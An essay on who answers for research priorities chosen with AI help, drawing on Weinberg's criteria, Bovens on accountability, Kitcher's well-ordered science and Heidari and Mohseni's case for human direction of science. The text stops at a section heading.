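# Accountability for research priorities chosen with AI: can a machine be held responsible, and must a human own the decision?

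## How research is chosen, and what it means to answer for a choice

Research takes money, staff time, computing power and instrument time, and there is never enough of these for every study somebody would like to do. An *allocation decision* is a choice about which research receives such resources, for example a grant, a salary or a week on a telescope. Many of these decisions rest on a *research priority*, a standing judgment that some questions deserve resources before others, as when a health ministry puts antibiotic resistance ahead of rarer conditions. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose research questions, rank proposals and discard candidates that no person ever looks at, and some people want them to decide outright which work gets funded. Whether anyone can hold a machine responsible for such a choice, or a human must own it, depends partly on how institutions choose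 research and partly on what "responsible" means, since people use the word in at least half a dozen senses.

### Who chooses now

In publicly funded science, several people and institutions help choose what research gets done. A government or legislature sets the total budget and often divides it among broad fields. Funding agencies invite proposals and ask panels of working scientists to judge them. A programme officer, an agency employee who looks after a portfolio of grants, typically picks the reviewers, weighs their scores against the rest of the portfolio and recommends which projects to pay for. The head of a laboratory decides who works on what, and a committee may share out time on an expensive instrument. In companies, managers decide what staff and machines will work on, with fewer formalities, and usually owe outsiders no explanation.

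The classic discussion of how to choose is *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964), by Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The essay, first published in the journal *Minerva* in 1963, began with the observation that scientists would eventually ask for more than society could give. United States government spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and while budgets grew that fast, administrators could avoid disappointing anyone. Weinberg expected really competent people to run short, perhaps before the money did. He warned scientists who disliked the subject that if they did not choose, congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget would choose for them. The essay became part of the training of people who run grants through the National Institutes of Health's *Science,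 Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, an anthology from the early 1970s.

Weinberg criticised expert panels because their members share the same enthusiasms. They know who does good work, but a panel of oceanographers will always recommend more money for oceanography. In such a system, he wrote, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same." He wanted every panel to include people from neighbouring fields, such as low-energy physicists on a high-energy physics panel, because specialists can judge how well research will go but are badly placed to say why anyone should want it.

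### A company picks 4,000 problems

As far as the public record shows, one recent allocation decision involved no such panel. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased internal AI model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the papers fall into 372 families of results, and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems to get them. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

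The computing was cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert very roughly to $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost about as much as the successes, the whole run cost about $400,000 to $4 million. Access to the model was scarcer than money, because nobody outside the company could use it, so OpenAI's list determined which open problems the model was tried on.

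In its announcement, OpenAI said that testing models on mathematics speeds up the development of tools for scientists, but it did not explain how it had picked those 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results came with the prompts used. An independent group of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had asked questions of roughly this kind. OpenAI had said that it was working with the group in a notice of 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Constantin reports that on 29 September the group asked AI laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models, and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. It feared "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field." A week later OpenAI took some of the group's advice. It published compute estimates, the number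 of problems attempted and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but said that it was important to go on evaluating its internal models on mathematics.

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a collection of unsolved problems on which to test AI systems. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board judges whether each is notable enough, with "Moderately Interesting" as the lowest grade it accepts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes this process publicly, so a mathematician who thinks a problem is trivial knows whom to write to and which standard to cite. A computer must also be able to verify the solution. This rule is sensible for a test, but it is unrelated to a problem's importance and favours some kinds of mathematics over others. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* raised a related concern in June 2026, that AI and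 the sort of problems it suits might disturb the field's incentives.

### Weinberg's criteria

Weinberg divided good reasons for choosing one field over another into two groups. Internal criteria concern how well a field's scientists do the science. There are two of these: whether the field is ready for exploitation, meaning that it has questions its methods can now answer, and whether its scientists are competent. Only people in the field can judge this, and panels mostly consider only these two criteria. But a field can meet both and still have no claim to public support, because the public doesn't owe support to a good scientist any more than to a good musician. To judge whether a field has such a claim, Weinberg used three external criteria.

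Of Weinberg's three kinds of merit, *technological merit* is the easiest to apply. Once a country has decided to build breeder reactors, measuring how many neutrons the fuel gives off deserves support because the reactors require it, though whether they are worth building is a separate question. He defined *scientific merit* unusually, by a field's value to other fields. Other things being equal, the field with the most merit is the one that "contributes most heavily to and illuminates most brightly its neighboring scientific disciplines." X-rays mattered because they let researchers in many other sciences see what they could not see before. *Social merit* is relevance to human welfare and to people's values, and he called it the most controversial. Nobody objects to more food or less sickness, but national prestige is harder to judge. It is unclear, for example, whether a man on the moon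 brings more of it than a polio vaccine or curing the waterlogged fields of the Indus valley.

He then graded five fields, which is what people argued about. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit and high marks for social merit. High-energy physics had excellent people and plenty to do, but he rated it poorly on all three external criteria and thought it took brilliant researchers away from work that would have done more for the rest of science. He would have raised its social mark if East and West had built a giant accelerator together. He rated nuclear energy very highly and admitted that he was biased about it. He thought the behavioural sciences mattered deeply to human life, but that their researchers did not seem to know how to attack the main problems. Manned space flight seemed to him remote from human affairs and from most of science.

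In *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who then headed the European accelerator laboratory CERN, accepted all three external criteria. He was even willing to define scientific merit by service to neighbouring fields, but he still rejected the low grade for high-energy physics. Two well-informed people can therefore accept the same criteria and still reach different verdicts.

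Some of that disagreement is about facts, particularly about the future. When physicists discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, nobody guessed that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules, and Weinberg conceded that his high-energy colleagues might be right about their own field in the same way. Better forecasting, by people or machines, could narrow this part of the dispute, but it would not settle how much each kind of merit should count. Suppose project A scores 8 for scientific merit and 2 for social merit, while project B scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, B wins 11 to 10. If scientific merit counts double, A wins 18 to 15. Measuring the projects further would not show which weighting is right.

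A ranking program has to contain such weights, whether or not anybody wrote them down as a view about what matters. Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States government weapons and research laboratory, draws on Weinberg to make this point in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). DeBardeleben says that the problem of values remains when selection is automated, because the values are built into ranking rules and the policies by which a facility admits experiments. One such rule can then shape an entire research programme.

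Weinberg allowed small-scale science to go ahead even if it scored zero on every external criterion, provided that the people were good and the field was ripe. Only "Big Science," which makes serious claims on society's resources, had to justify itself from outside. AI makes that line harder to draw. One attempt to prove a theorem for a few hundred dollars is clearly small science, but four thousand such attempts, on a model that nobody else can use, seem less like it.

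### Four degrees of AI involvement

"AI chose the research" can describe different arrangements. In the mildest, a system *suggests* ideas, adding to the options people choose from. It may also *rank* the candidates without removing any. It may *screen out* some candidates, so that people see only the rest. Or it may *decide*, so that its output commits the money or the instrument without further human approval.

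Google's Co-Scientist generates biomedical hypotheses and has AI agents debate and rank them. It belongs with the ranking systems because, by DeBardeleben's account, human experts chose which hypotheses received laboratory time in the published tests. Rankings can also influence what people consider important. Leech and colleagues measured the importance of the OpenAI release partly by counting how many of its problems were on a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, which reflects the judgment of AI systems.

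How much an AI system decides depends on what people do with its output, so its role can change without any change in its code. If a system ranks 10,000 candidates and the reviewer has time to read forty, the ranking has screened out the other 9,960. If a funder routinely pays for the top ten, the ranking determines which projects get funded. *Delegation* means letting an AI system settle an allocation decision rather than advise on it, so by that definition the decision about the screened-out candidates has already been delegated. This is easy to miss because a person still makes the final pick and the process looks like advice.

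DeBardeleben proposes that institutions sort an agent's actions into those that are advisory, those that need approval, and those it may perform alone. Drafting a proposal and reserving time on a facility would fall under different rules. I would give screening its own category, but even without one, the sorting requires someone to state in advance what the system may do.

### Six things that "responsible" can mean

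*Causal responsibility* is the least demanding sense of responsibility. It requires only having helped to bring about an outcome, so a late frost can be causally responsible for a ruined harvest. *Attributability* also requires that the choice express the agent's own values or judgment, so that it reflects on that agent. A sleepwalker who knocks over a vase causes the damage, but the act doesn't reveal what the sleepwalker cares about. *Answerability* means being open to a demand for one's reasons and able to give them.

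*Accountability* also involves other people. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article on the government of the European Union, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a group of citizens, and each will ask about different things. For example, a parliament may want to know what a research programme did for the country, while an auditor checks how the money was spent.

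The clause about consequences is important because Bovens uses the possibility of sanctions to distinguish being held to account from merely giving out information. The sanctions need not ever be imposed, and they can be informal, such as a wrecked reputation, as well as fines and dismissals. Publishing records is therefore not enough, since there may be no forum that examines them. By this test, the mathematicians' advisory group was at most a weak forum for OpenAI. It could question and criticise, and criticism can hurt a company, but OpenAI had no formal obligation to satisfy it.

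*Two Concepts of Accountability*, a later article by Bovens, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an official accountable. An AI system might show something like the virtue by keeping perfect logs and explaining every ranking on request, even though no forum could make it face consequences.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can fall on someone who did not make the choice, as when an employer pays for a driver's accident. *Ownership* is the most demanding of the six. A named person or body owns a decision if they accept it as their own, can give reasons for it, had the power to refuse it, and bear the consequences. A signature shows acceptance but does not establish the other three conditions.

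Responsibility was hard to assign in large organisations long before AI. So many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or the person at the top, every member equally, or each person in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last approach the fairest, but it requires someone to reconstruct each contribution, which becomes difficult when some of them came from software.

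### Ten thousand materials and two places on the schedule

DeBardeleben imagines a laboratory looking for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Teams of AI agents generate 10,000 candidate compositions and use simulations to reduce them to forty. The programme chooses six for synthesis, and only two fit the available instrument schedule.

Before the agents start, people set a research priority by deciding that such a material is worth looking for, and a funder can ask them why. The agents then suggest 10,000 compositions. The instructions and starting assumptions that people gave the agents affect which compositions are suggested, and any others are never considered. Whoever wrote the instructions can explain them. The agents can produce an explanation for any candidate, though philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to giving reasons.

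The cut from 10,000 to forty removes 99.6 per cent of the candidates, and quite possibly no person considers any of those individually. The agents and their simulations come closest to having made the choice, and behind them are the people who built the models and set the pass mark. Those people can explain the pass mark, but to find out why a particular alloy failed, they would have to check the records, if the system kept any. DeBardeleben also warns that the surviving candidates may all look plausible but rest on the same mistaken assumption. Nobody would notice this by inspecting them one at a time.

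At the next step the programme's staff choose six of the forty candidates. This fits the ordinary picture of a decision well, because they can compare the candidates, give reasons and refuse, but their reasons cover only the forty they saw. Four of the six then drop out for lack of instrument time. The people who drew up the schedule may have done so months earlier, without having heard of any of these materials. They can explain the schedule, but perhaps not why these four materials should wait. The project leader may still have to choose between the candidate the laboratory would learn most from and the one needed for an urgent mission, which is a small-scale version of Weinberg's conflict between scientific and social merit.

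Suppose the simulation contains a wrong figure for how fast metals corrode at high temperature. It rejects the one alloy that would have worked and passes another that shatters during the test and damages the instrument, which belongs to a different institution. The wrong figure, the modeller who entered it, the agents that relied on it and the staff who chose the brittle alloy are all causally responsible. The choice of the brittle alloy is attributable to the staff because it expressed their judgment, but the rejection of the good alloy expressed no person's judgment of that alloy. The modeller is answerable for the figure, and the staff for having trusted the simulation. The project leader is accountable to the laboratory's director, who can demand an explanation and end the project. The laboratory may be liable for the repair under its contract with the instrument's owner, although its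 lawyers and accountants had no part in choosing the sample.

The staff own the choice of six if they had the time and information to refuse it. It is harder to say who owns the 9,960 rejections. DeBardeleben wants the institution to name an owner for every ranking rule, and for consequential actions even when no person selected the intermediate steps. Without a named owner, the laboratory may find someone to explain the simulation and someone to pay for the instrument, but nobody who accepted the rejection of the good alloy as their own decision.

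## The view that people must set the direction of science

An institution could name an owner for every ranking rule and still let an AI system pick all of its research, if the owner adopts whatever the system recommends. Some philosophers and scientists think this would be wrong even if the system chose better than people do, though the reason is not obvious. They argue that research serves human ends and that people have to decide what those ends are. Their argument is about authority, not skill, so they expect it to hold even when AI systems are better scientists than any human.

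### Values that change

*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, January 2025) presents a debate among four groups of scientists about the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Two participants, Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind and the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman, argued that people should keep deciding what science works on, however capable AI becomes.

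Every field has to keep asking which problems are interesting, significant and timely. Data help to answer this, but Botvinick and Gershman point out that the answers also depend on moral and cultural sensibilities, which change. Scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disorder or genetics through the lens of eugenics. Restrictions on animal experiments have grown, and Western climatologists now pay attention to regions they used to neglect. Engineers might one day build an AI system whose choices match the views people hold today, but Botvinick and Gershman oppose letting the system govern how human views evolve.

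A system that exactly matched the prevailing views of 1950, if allowed to choose research topics in psychiatry for the next fifty years, would probably have kept funding attempts to cure homosexuality. Those studies would have made it harder for people to see that there was nothing to cure, because people form their views partly from what researchers report. Retraining the system on current opinion every year would have helped less than one might hope, because its earlier choices would have shaped that opinion.

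Another group in the debate, led by Eric Schulz, saw no need for the restriction. If an AI system had a record of picking fruitful topics, Schulz's group would let it pick them, within ethical and legal guidelines. They argued that nobody knows in advance which directions will succeed, so scientists "should take any help we can get." But somebody has to decide what counts as fruitful. The system's record would depend on whether it was measured by citations, patents or lives saved, and choosing the measure is the sort of judgment that Botvinick and Gershman want to reserve for people. Schulz's group could accept this and still say that once people have chosen the measure, the system should choose the topics. The two sides would then disagree about how detailed human direction has to be, which Botvinick and Gershman do not specify.

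### Kitcher on which truths matter

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher developed the fullest account of why significance depends on people. He starts from the claim that most truths are not worth having. *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (Brown 2010) gives the example of the endless truths about where things are in Brown's office. Kitcher compares science to map-making. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out most streets, which makes it good for catching trains but useless for hiking. No atlas could serve every purpose, and no map could include everything. Likewise, which truths count as significant depends on the interests and history of a particular group of people.

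Some philosophers hoped to find a goal for science that did not depend on anyone's interests, such as discovering the laws of nature. Kitcher asked why those laws would be worth having, and thought any good answer would depend on what people want or wonder about. In his 2001 book he traced significance through chains of questions. On his account, a technical measurement matters because a larger question depends on it, and the larger question matters because it serves a practical goal or because people are naturally curious about it. Brown doubts that natural curiosity can make a question significant, since people may not agree on what they find interesting.

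In Kitcher's earlier book, according to Brown's review of *Science in a Democratic Society*, scientists could work out what was significant and then hand the result to a public deliberation. By 2011, Kitcher held that the significant problems are the ones the deliberation would select, and he calls science *well-ordered* when it pursues them.

Kitcher's *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013) describes how this ideal deliberation would go. The participants represent every point of view, including those of people in countries too poor to fund research and of people not yet born. Tutors first tell them what scientists know and correct their factual mistakes. They also teach some history of science, so that nobody dismisses research on fruit flies as useless. Thomas Hunt Morgan's work on the flies eventually led to the molecular biology behind much of modern medicine. The participants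 then revise their aims in light of what they have learned.

Next they draw up a plan of research together, each trying to help all the others achieve their aims as far as possible. If they support too many lines of work, none will have enough money to succeed, so they have to leave some out. They may choose an unlikely but huge benefit over a likely but small one. They also decide how accurate and reliable each answer needs to be, because greater accuracy takes money from other questions. They can include questions of pure curiosity if enough people would find the answers interesting enough. Later generations will have to revise the plan, but Kitcher regards this as no worse than families revising their own plans for the future.

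The tutoring is meant to prevent what Kitcher calls the tyranny of ignorance, in which uninformed majorities pick the projects, and the wide membership is meant to keep scientists from simply pleasing themselves. Kitcher traces scientists' insistence on autonomy to the seventeenth century, when the Royal Society admitted only gentlemen and their research had little effect on anyone else. *Science's Social Responsibility*, a review of his 2001 book in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes him for setting up two extremes and settling between them, which let him avoid the most plausible versions of the views he rejected.

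Kitcher did commit to one result. Under his *fair share principle*, research money for equally tractable diseases would follow the burden each disease causes, so a disease that causes ten times as much suffering would get ten times as much money. He says many diseases of the world's poor receive at most a hundredth of their fair share. In *Science Was and Can Never Be Value-Free* (governance across borders, 2026), Leonhard Dobusch applies the same example to AI, arguing that whoever sets the criteria for ranking drug projects has to decide whether millions of poor patients count for more than a profitable therapy for the rich.

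### The oracle and the two-part test

The most developed version of the argument is *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026), by Heidari and Mohseni, a computer scientist and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. They ask readers to imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly. It will supply a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture, but it won't explain why its answers are right, and people may be unable to work that out. Heidari and Mohseni think most people would use the answers, and should. But someone would still have to decide which questions to ask and what the answers mean for human life. Nobody could explain why the vaccine works, or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

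The oracle illustrates a deliberate assumption by Heidari and Mohseni that AI does the main work of science faster than people do, with fewer mistakes and less bias. They assume this so that nobody can answer them by pointing to a better model. The assumption covers only AI's competence, and they say that their conclusion does not depend on AI failing to share human values.

Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world together, and to keep that understanding alive in each new generation, in the service of human ends. From this they derive a test with two parts. The *human understanding* part allows researchers to delegate a task to AI only if the scientific community can still understand, defend and challenge the results without AI, and keeps the skills to do so. The *human direction* part requires that accountable people continue to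 judge which questions matter and what findings mean for human ends. They base this second part on collective self-determination, arguing that a society governs its world only if its members can decide together what to pursue.

Heidari and Mohseni divide authority over research between two groups and say that neither should hand its share to AI. Stakeholders, meaning public institutions and the communities that research affects, have authority over its goals, priorities and uses. Researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation. Kitcher drew a similar line. Longino (2002), in *Science and the Common Good*, describes his well-ordered science as putting the research agenda and its applications, but not the methods, under public control. Heidari and Mohseni admit that the line is blurred. How much evidence a drug needs before doctors use it looks like a question of method,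 but it also depends on how bad a mistake would be for patients, so the two groups may have to decide it together.

In practice, an AI system may propose any number of questions, but a named researcher must answer for each one the team pursues, give reasons for endorsing it, and have real power to reject it. Heidari and Mohseni emphasize answering for the choice because nobody can observe whether a person truly chose a hypothesis that a machine had ranked first.

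Their own paper shows the difficulty, because without its long statement on AI use, no reader could have told which words came from whom. In the statement, Heidari reports that the wording of the two-part test came from suggestions by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and that she adopted it with minor changes. She herself decided to call the second part "human direction". This is acceptable by the paper's standard, because two named people endorse the test and defend it.

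### If an AI knew our values perfectly

Suppose an AI system understood human values perfectly. It could then choose research that served the public better than today's funders do, and it is hard to see why anyone should stop it. Heidari and Mohseni raise this objection against themselves and accept the supposition for the sake of argument. Their reply can be set out in steps:

1. An AI system could predict perfectly what people value and which research they would choose.
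2. What people ought to pursue is not a fixed fact waiting for such a system to discover it. People settle it partly by deliberating.
3. A decision about ends gets its authority from the deliberation and choice of the people it affects. A correct forecast of their choice does not have this authority.
4. Setting research priorities, and deciding what major findings mean for people, are decisions about ends that are important enough to need this authority.
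5. If an AI system settles these matters, it bypasses the deliberation.
6. So people should settle them, even when the system would have chosen the same thing.

An analogy with elections supports the third step. Even if an AI system could predict the result of an election with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote.

**Can anyone predict the choice?** The first step of the argument concedes that the choice can be predicted, so evidence against that step does not weaken the argument. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) provides some. It compared AI agents playing citizens with a real deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of people learn about an issue, discuss it, and answer the same questions before and after. Three things were distinct: whether the exchange looked like deliberation, whether the agents' views matched the population's, and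 whether agents changed their minds because of what other agents said. A simulated debate can therefore look convincing but be a poor guide to what the public would conclude.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a public has no collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. A quick poll, a weekend of discussion and a national vote can give different results, each a reasonable picture of what people want. Even if an AI could predict all three perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which one counts.

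**Are ends settled by deliberating?** Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher for the second step, but he gives them less support than they suggest. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, distinguishes two kinds of ideal. With an ideal *procedure*, such as a fair election, people have to carry out the procedure to get the answer. With an ideal *answer*, the procedure only describes the right result, and people can reach that result by any other route. Kitcher's ideal for the research agenda is an ideal answer. In his 2001 book, he wrote that science is well-ordered when its institutions reliably produce the investigations that ideal deliberators would have chosen, and that staging the discussion across a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea."

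An AI system that printed out the ideal deliberators' list would meet Kitcher's standard perfectly, even if nobody had deliberated. Heidari and Mohseni need something closer to the view of the American philosopher John Dewey. According to Brown's review, Dewey would have preferred real public engagement even if its results strayed from the ideal ones, whereas Kitcher seems content with rule by an elite if it gets close to the right answer. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that neither Kitcher's reasons nor the traditional arguments for democracy justify measuring science against a hypothetical deliberation.

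Larroulet Philippi's criticism of Kitcher supports the second step more than Kitcher does. He argues that nobody can work out what the ideal deliberators would decide, and that even the fair share principle does not follow from the description of them. Suppose there is $100 million to spend on two equally tractable diseases. The first is usually mild but so common that it causes 90 per cent of the suffering, while the second is rare and terrible. The fair share principle gives the first disease $90 million. If every patient group has an equal claim to an effort on its behalf, each disease gets $50 million. A rule that favours the worst-off might give most of the money to the second.

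Kitcher does not say which rule well-informed and considerate people would pick. If the answer is only hard for us to work out, a perfect AI could tell us. But if being well-informed and considerate does not settle which rule they would pick, there is no answer for the AI to find until actual people choose one. I think the latter is more likely for conflicts of this kind, and it is the best reason to accept the second step.

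In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which Revel and Pénigaud retell, a computer called Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. Even if Multivac always chooses the government that citizens would have elected, they have not elected it. The analogy with elections shows at least that accuracy alone cannot give a choice authority.

It is less clear that this argument shows what research priorities need. The law gives citizens a vote on who governs, but not on whether to study superconductors. Elected governments make thousands of decisions that nobody votes on, and people mostly accept that officials have the authority to make them. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) explains that the political philosopher Philip Pettit does not require citizens to deliberate on every decision. On his view, it is enough that officials act on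 reasons everyone could accept and that citizens can contest what they do. If authority can pass from voters to a funding agency in this way, it might also pass to an AI system that a legislature had authorised, as some defenders of delegation propose. The third step rules out a machine that takes over because its forecasts are good, but not one that the public has appointed.

Full deliberation is demanding, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that communities reserve it for major decisions, as legislatures do. People can delegate routine choices if they keep control of the standards and the power to say no. Yet Heidari and Mohseni also describe choosing among thousands of drug candidates as a judgment about what we care about, which seems too broad. If all the candidates treat the same disease in the same patients, the main question is which will work, and they already assume that AI is better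 at answering that. The choice becomes a judgment about what we care about when the candidates would help different people. For example, a drug that must stay refrigerated is of little use to patients without electricity.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), people gave an AI agent an area of research in one or two sentences, and in five consecutive runs the agent picked its own question and carried it through to a finished paper. In earlier development runs, instructions that named computer science as the field had led the same model to study computer caches and document retrieval. Changing one sentence of those instructions was enough to turn it to societal problems. Within the area it was given, however, the agent's choices seemed to concentrate where data and outputs were openly available. A health problem in a region that publishes little data could therefore be passed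 over without anyone deciding that it should be, and a person who takes responsibility only for the initial instruction would not notice.

AI bypasses deliberation only if its output settles the matter. A citizens' assembly that argues over an agenda drafted by AI is still deliberating. Heidari and Mohseni welcome tools that gather people's preferences and suggest research agendas, but they ask people to set the standards for judging the proposals, adopt proposals for reasons they can state, and be open about any they override. Revel and Pénigaud likewise want communities to use such tools for guidance and not to let them make binding decisions. They also warn of overreliance, in which people mistake the machine's summary of their views for the decision itself. Even if an assembly kept all its formal powers, few members might bother to argue with a forecast that is usually right.

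### Priorities that already bypass the public

Scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected. Heidari and Mohseni include this point in the objection they raise against their own view, and it is the hardest part of that objection to answer. According to a review of his work in *American Scientist*, Kitcher calls the present arrangement *external elitism*, in which scientists decide together with a privileged group of outsiders who have the money. Fernández Pinto (2015), in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science*, argues that Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science offers limited guidance when so much science is commercial. OpenAI's choice of 4,000 mathematics problems fits this pattern, since the company told the public about the list only after its model had worked through it.

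Putting people in charge of research priorities does not necessarily give the public a say in them. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) criticises Genesis, a United States government programme that links 17 national laboratories with partners including Nvidia and OpenAI to do science with AI. According to the essay, Genesis encodes the agenda that the institutions behind it had when they built it, under an administration that had downgraded climate research. Even if nobody forbids climate questions, work outside the programme will be slower, less visible and harder to fund. Yet identifiable officials set up Genesis, so it could formally meet a requirement that accountable humans choose the priorities while most of the public had no part in the choice.

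Heidari and Mohseni answer that the failings of current practice are a reason to make deliberation about research more inclusive, not to replace it. As a first step, Kitcher proposed surveying what science could now achieve and what people need across the whole world, including countries that do little research, and asking a representative group of well-tutored people to balance the two. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes giving affected communities a say in research objectives, particularly when experiments put them at risk or when discoveries concern their data or environment.

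This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abandon public deliberation permanently, but a weaker one to a funder who has to spend a budget this year and can use either a closed panel or an AI system that draws on a broad survey of what the public wants. Neither option involves the public deliberation that is supposed to confer authority, so the third step of the argument counts equally against both. If the AI system's list is closer to what people would choose, it looks like the better option. Heidari and Mohseni are left with a practical reason. Human judgment is a check that does not depend on the system being checked, and people need such a check until they can confirm the reliability and aims of AI without relying on AI. But they concede that this reason would be weaker if researchers solved alignment and could verify that they had.

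### A machine or an official

Suppose a programme officer and an AI system would each fund the same ten projects without consulting anyone. There is a serious case against the intuitive view that the machine's choice is worse.

Sparks and Jayaram start from a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as not being subject to anyone else's arbitrary will. A slave with a kind master is unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Officials with discretion hold a milder form of this power, which gives the people below them a reason to flatter them. An automated system has no will, so on this view it cannot dominate anyone, and applicants gain nothing by flattering it. One objection is that the system carries out the will of whoever built it. Sparks and Jayaram therefore add three conditions, none of which a bank's private loan algorithm meets: the people's representatives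 should put the system in place, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should weigh only factors that everyone could accept.

They write about the administration of law, where a rule already exists and somebody has to apply it. Setting research priorities is more like making the law. Their argument gives an agency a reason to automate applying publicly chosen priorities to 3,000 applications, but little reason to automate choosing them. A company's private system for choosing research would have the same faults as the bank's.

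Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that handing high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade the dignity of both the people who hand them over and the people they affect, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. The argument applies where people already have duties to each other because of their roles, as judges, doctors and citizens do. A health ministry deciding which diseases to study may have such a duty to patients, but an observatory less clearly has one to an astronomer who wants a night on the telescope.

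*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that the standards philosophers use to judge human rulers apply with less force to algorithms. An official who governs in secret violates obligations to the public, but algorithms do not seem to have such obligations. Anyone who thinks that algorithmic rule is illegitimate therefore needs new grounds for that view.

Botvinick and Gershman's point about changing values could be one such ground. Officials absorb the views of the society they live in, and when they retire, their successors often see things differently, so priorities change along with society's views even without formal deliberation. An AI system used by many funders could keep priorities fixed, or move them in a direction that nobody chose. This is a difference of degree, since engineers can retrain a system and some officials stay for thirty years. Heidari and Mohseni do not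 claim that the difference between people and machines is permanent either. They say that if AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, the wider community would have to decide how to share the job of setting science's direction with them.

### When speed matters more than understanding

Human-led research can be slower, and when people are dying, delay means more deaths. This is a main argument of those who favour delegation. Heidari and Mohseni separate two cases. In the first, doctors use a treatment that works in trials before anybody understands why, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. This case needs no exception to the test, provided the scientific record labels the finding as verified but not yet understood. In the second, harder case, the research itself has to skip the work of understanding, for instance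 by leaving both the experiments and their interpretation entirely to AI.

For such cases they propose an urgent-need track, which suspends the human understanding part of the test under four conditions. The stakes must be exceptional. The stakeholders or their legitimate representatives must decide on the suspension democratically and disclose it. Afterwards, researchers must give priority to understanding the results. The human direction part still applies throughout.

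In an epidemic, a parliament could vote to let AI systems run the whole search for a drug. People would still have to decide whether this disease should come first, which side effects were tolerable and who should get the drug before others. The vote could take weeks, so a parliament might have to agree on the terms before an emergency.

Keeping control of direction while giving up understanding is also harder than the proposal suggests. If AI interprets the trial, it may report that the benefits outweigh the risks. That conclusion combines a finding about what the drug does with a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and the exception covers only the finding. Somebody has to separate the two, which takes some understanding of the trial. Heidari and Mohseni themselves write that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand. A parliament that did not understand the trial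 could still refuse the drug, but it would have little basis for deciding except the AI's account of the evidence.

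## The view that each decision needs a person who answers for it

Many research decisions raise no question about which goals to pursue, such as a choice among drugs that would treat the same disease in the same patients. The case for human direction gives little reason to stop an AI system from making these decisions. Some people still want a named human to answer for them, for two reasons that do not depend on who has authority over goals. The institutional reason is that organisations can trust people with power partly because people have something to lose by misusing it. The relational reason concerns what people owe someone when they refuse that person something important.

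Three invented cases can test both reasons. A funding agency's AI system rejects a biologist's grant application, and she has to lay off two of her staff. An observatory's scheduling system refuses an astronomer a night on the telescope. A health ministry closes its research programme on a rare disease because an AI ranking put it last, and the country's 900 patients read about the closure in the news. Assume each system chose as well as the best human expert would have.

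### A page from an IBM training course

People who hold the institutional view often share a photograph of a printed page with the sentence "A computer can never be held accountable" and, below that, "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision." They usually credit the page to IBM and date it to 1979.

Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, collected what people know about the origin of the photographed page. As far as Willison could find, the photograph first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet by bumblebike, who said the page came from internal IBM training in 1979. The page had turned up among the work papers of somebody's father, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing, who also looked into it, wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where a staff member searched several times and found nothing. The failed search proves little,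 since IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives.

The evidence therefore consists of one photograph and one person's word about its date. The page may well be genuine, but nobody has shown who wrote it or whether it ever reflected company policy. Even so, the attribution has become more definite as people have repeated it. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, a January 2025 article on IBM's own website, opens with the line and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", although Willison found no trace of a manual.

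The reasoning on the page also has a gap. The second sentence follows from the first only if whatever makes a decision must also be accountable for it. A computer that reorders stock for a warehouse makes a minor management decision, and the company can hold the warehouse manager accountable for it.

### What a person stands to lose

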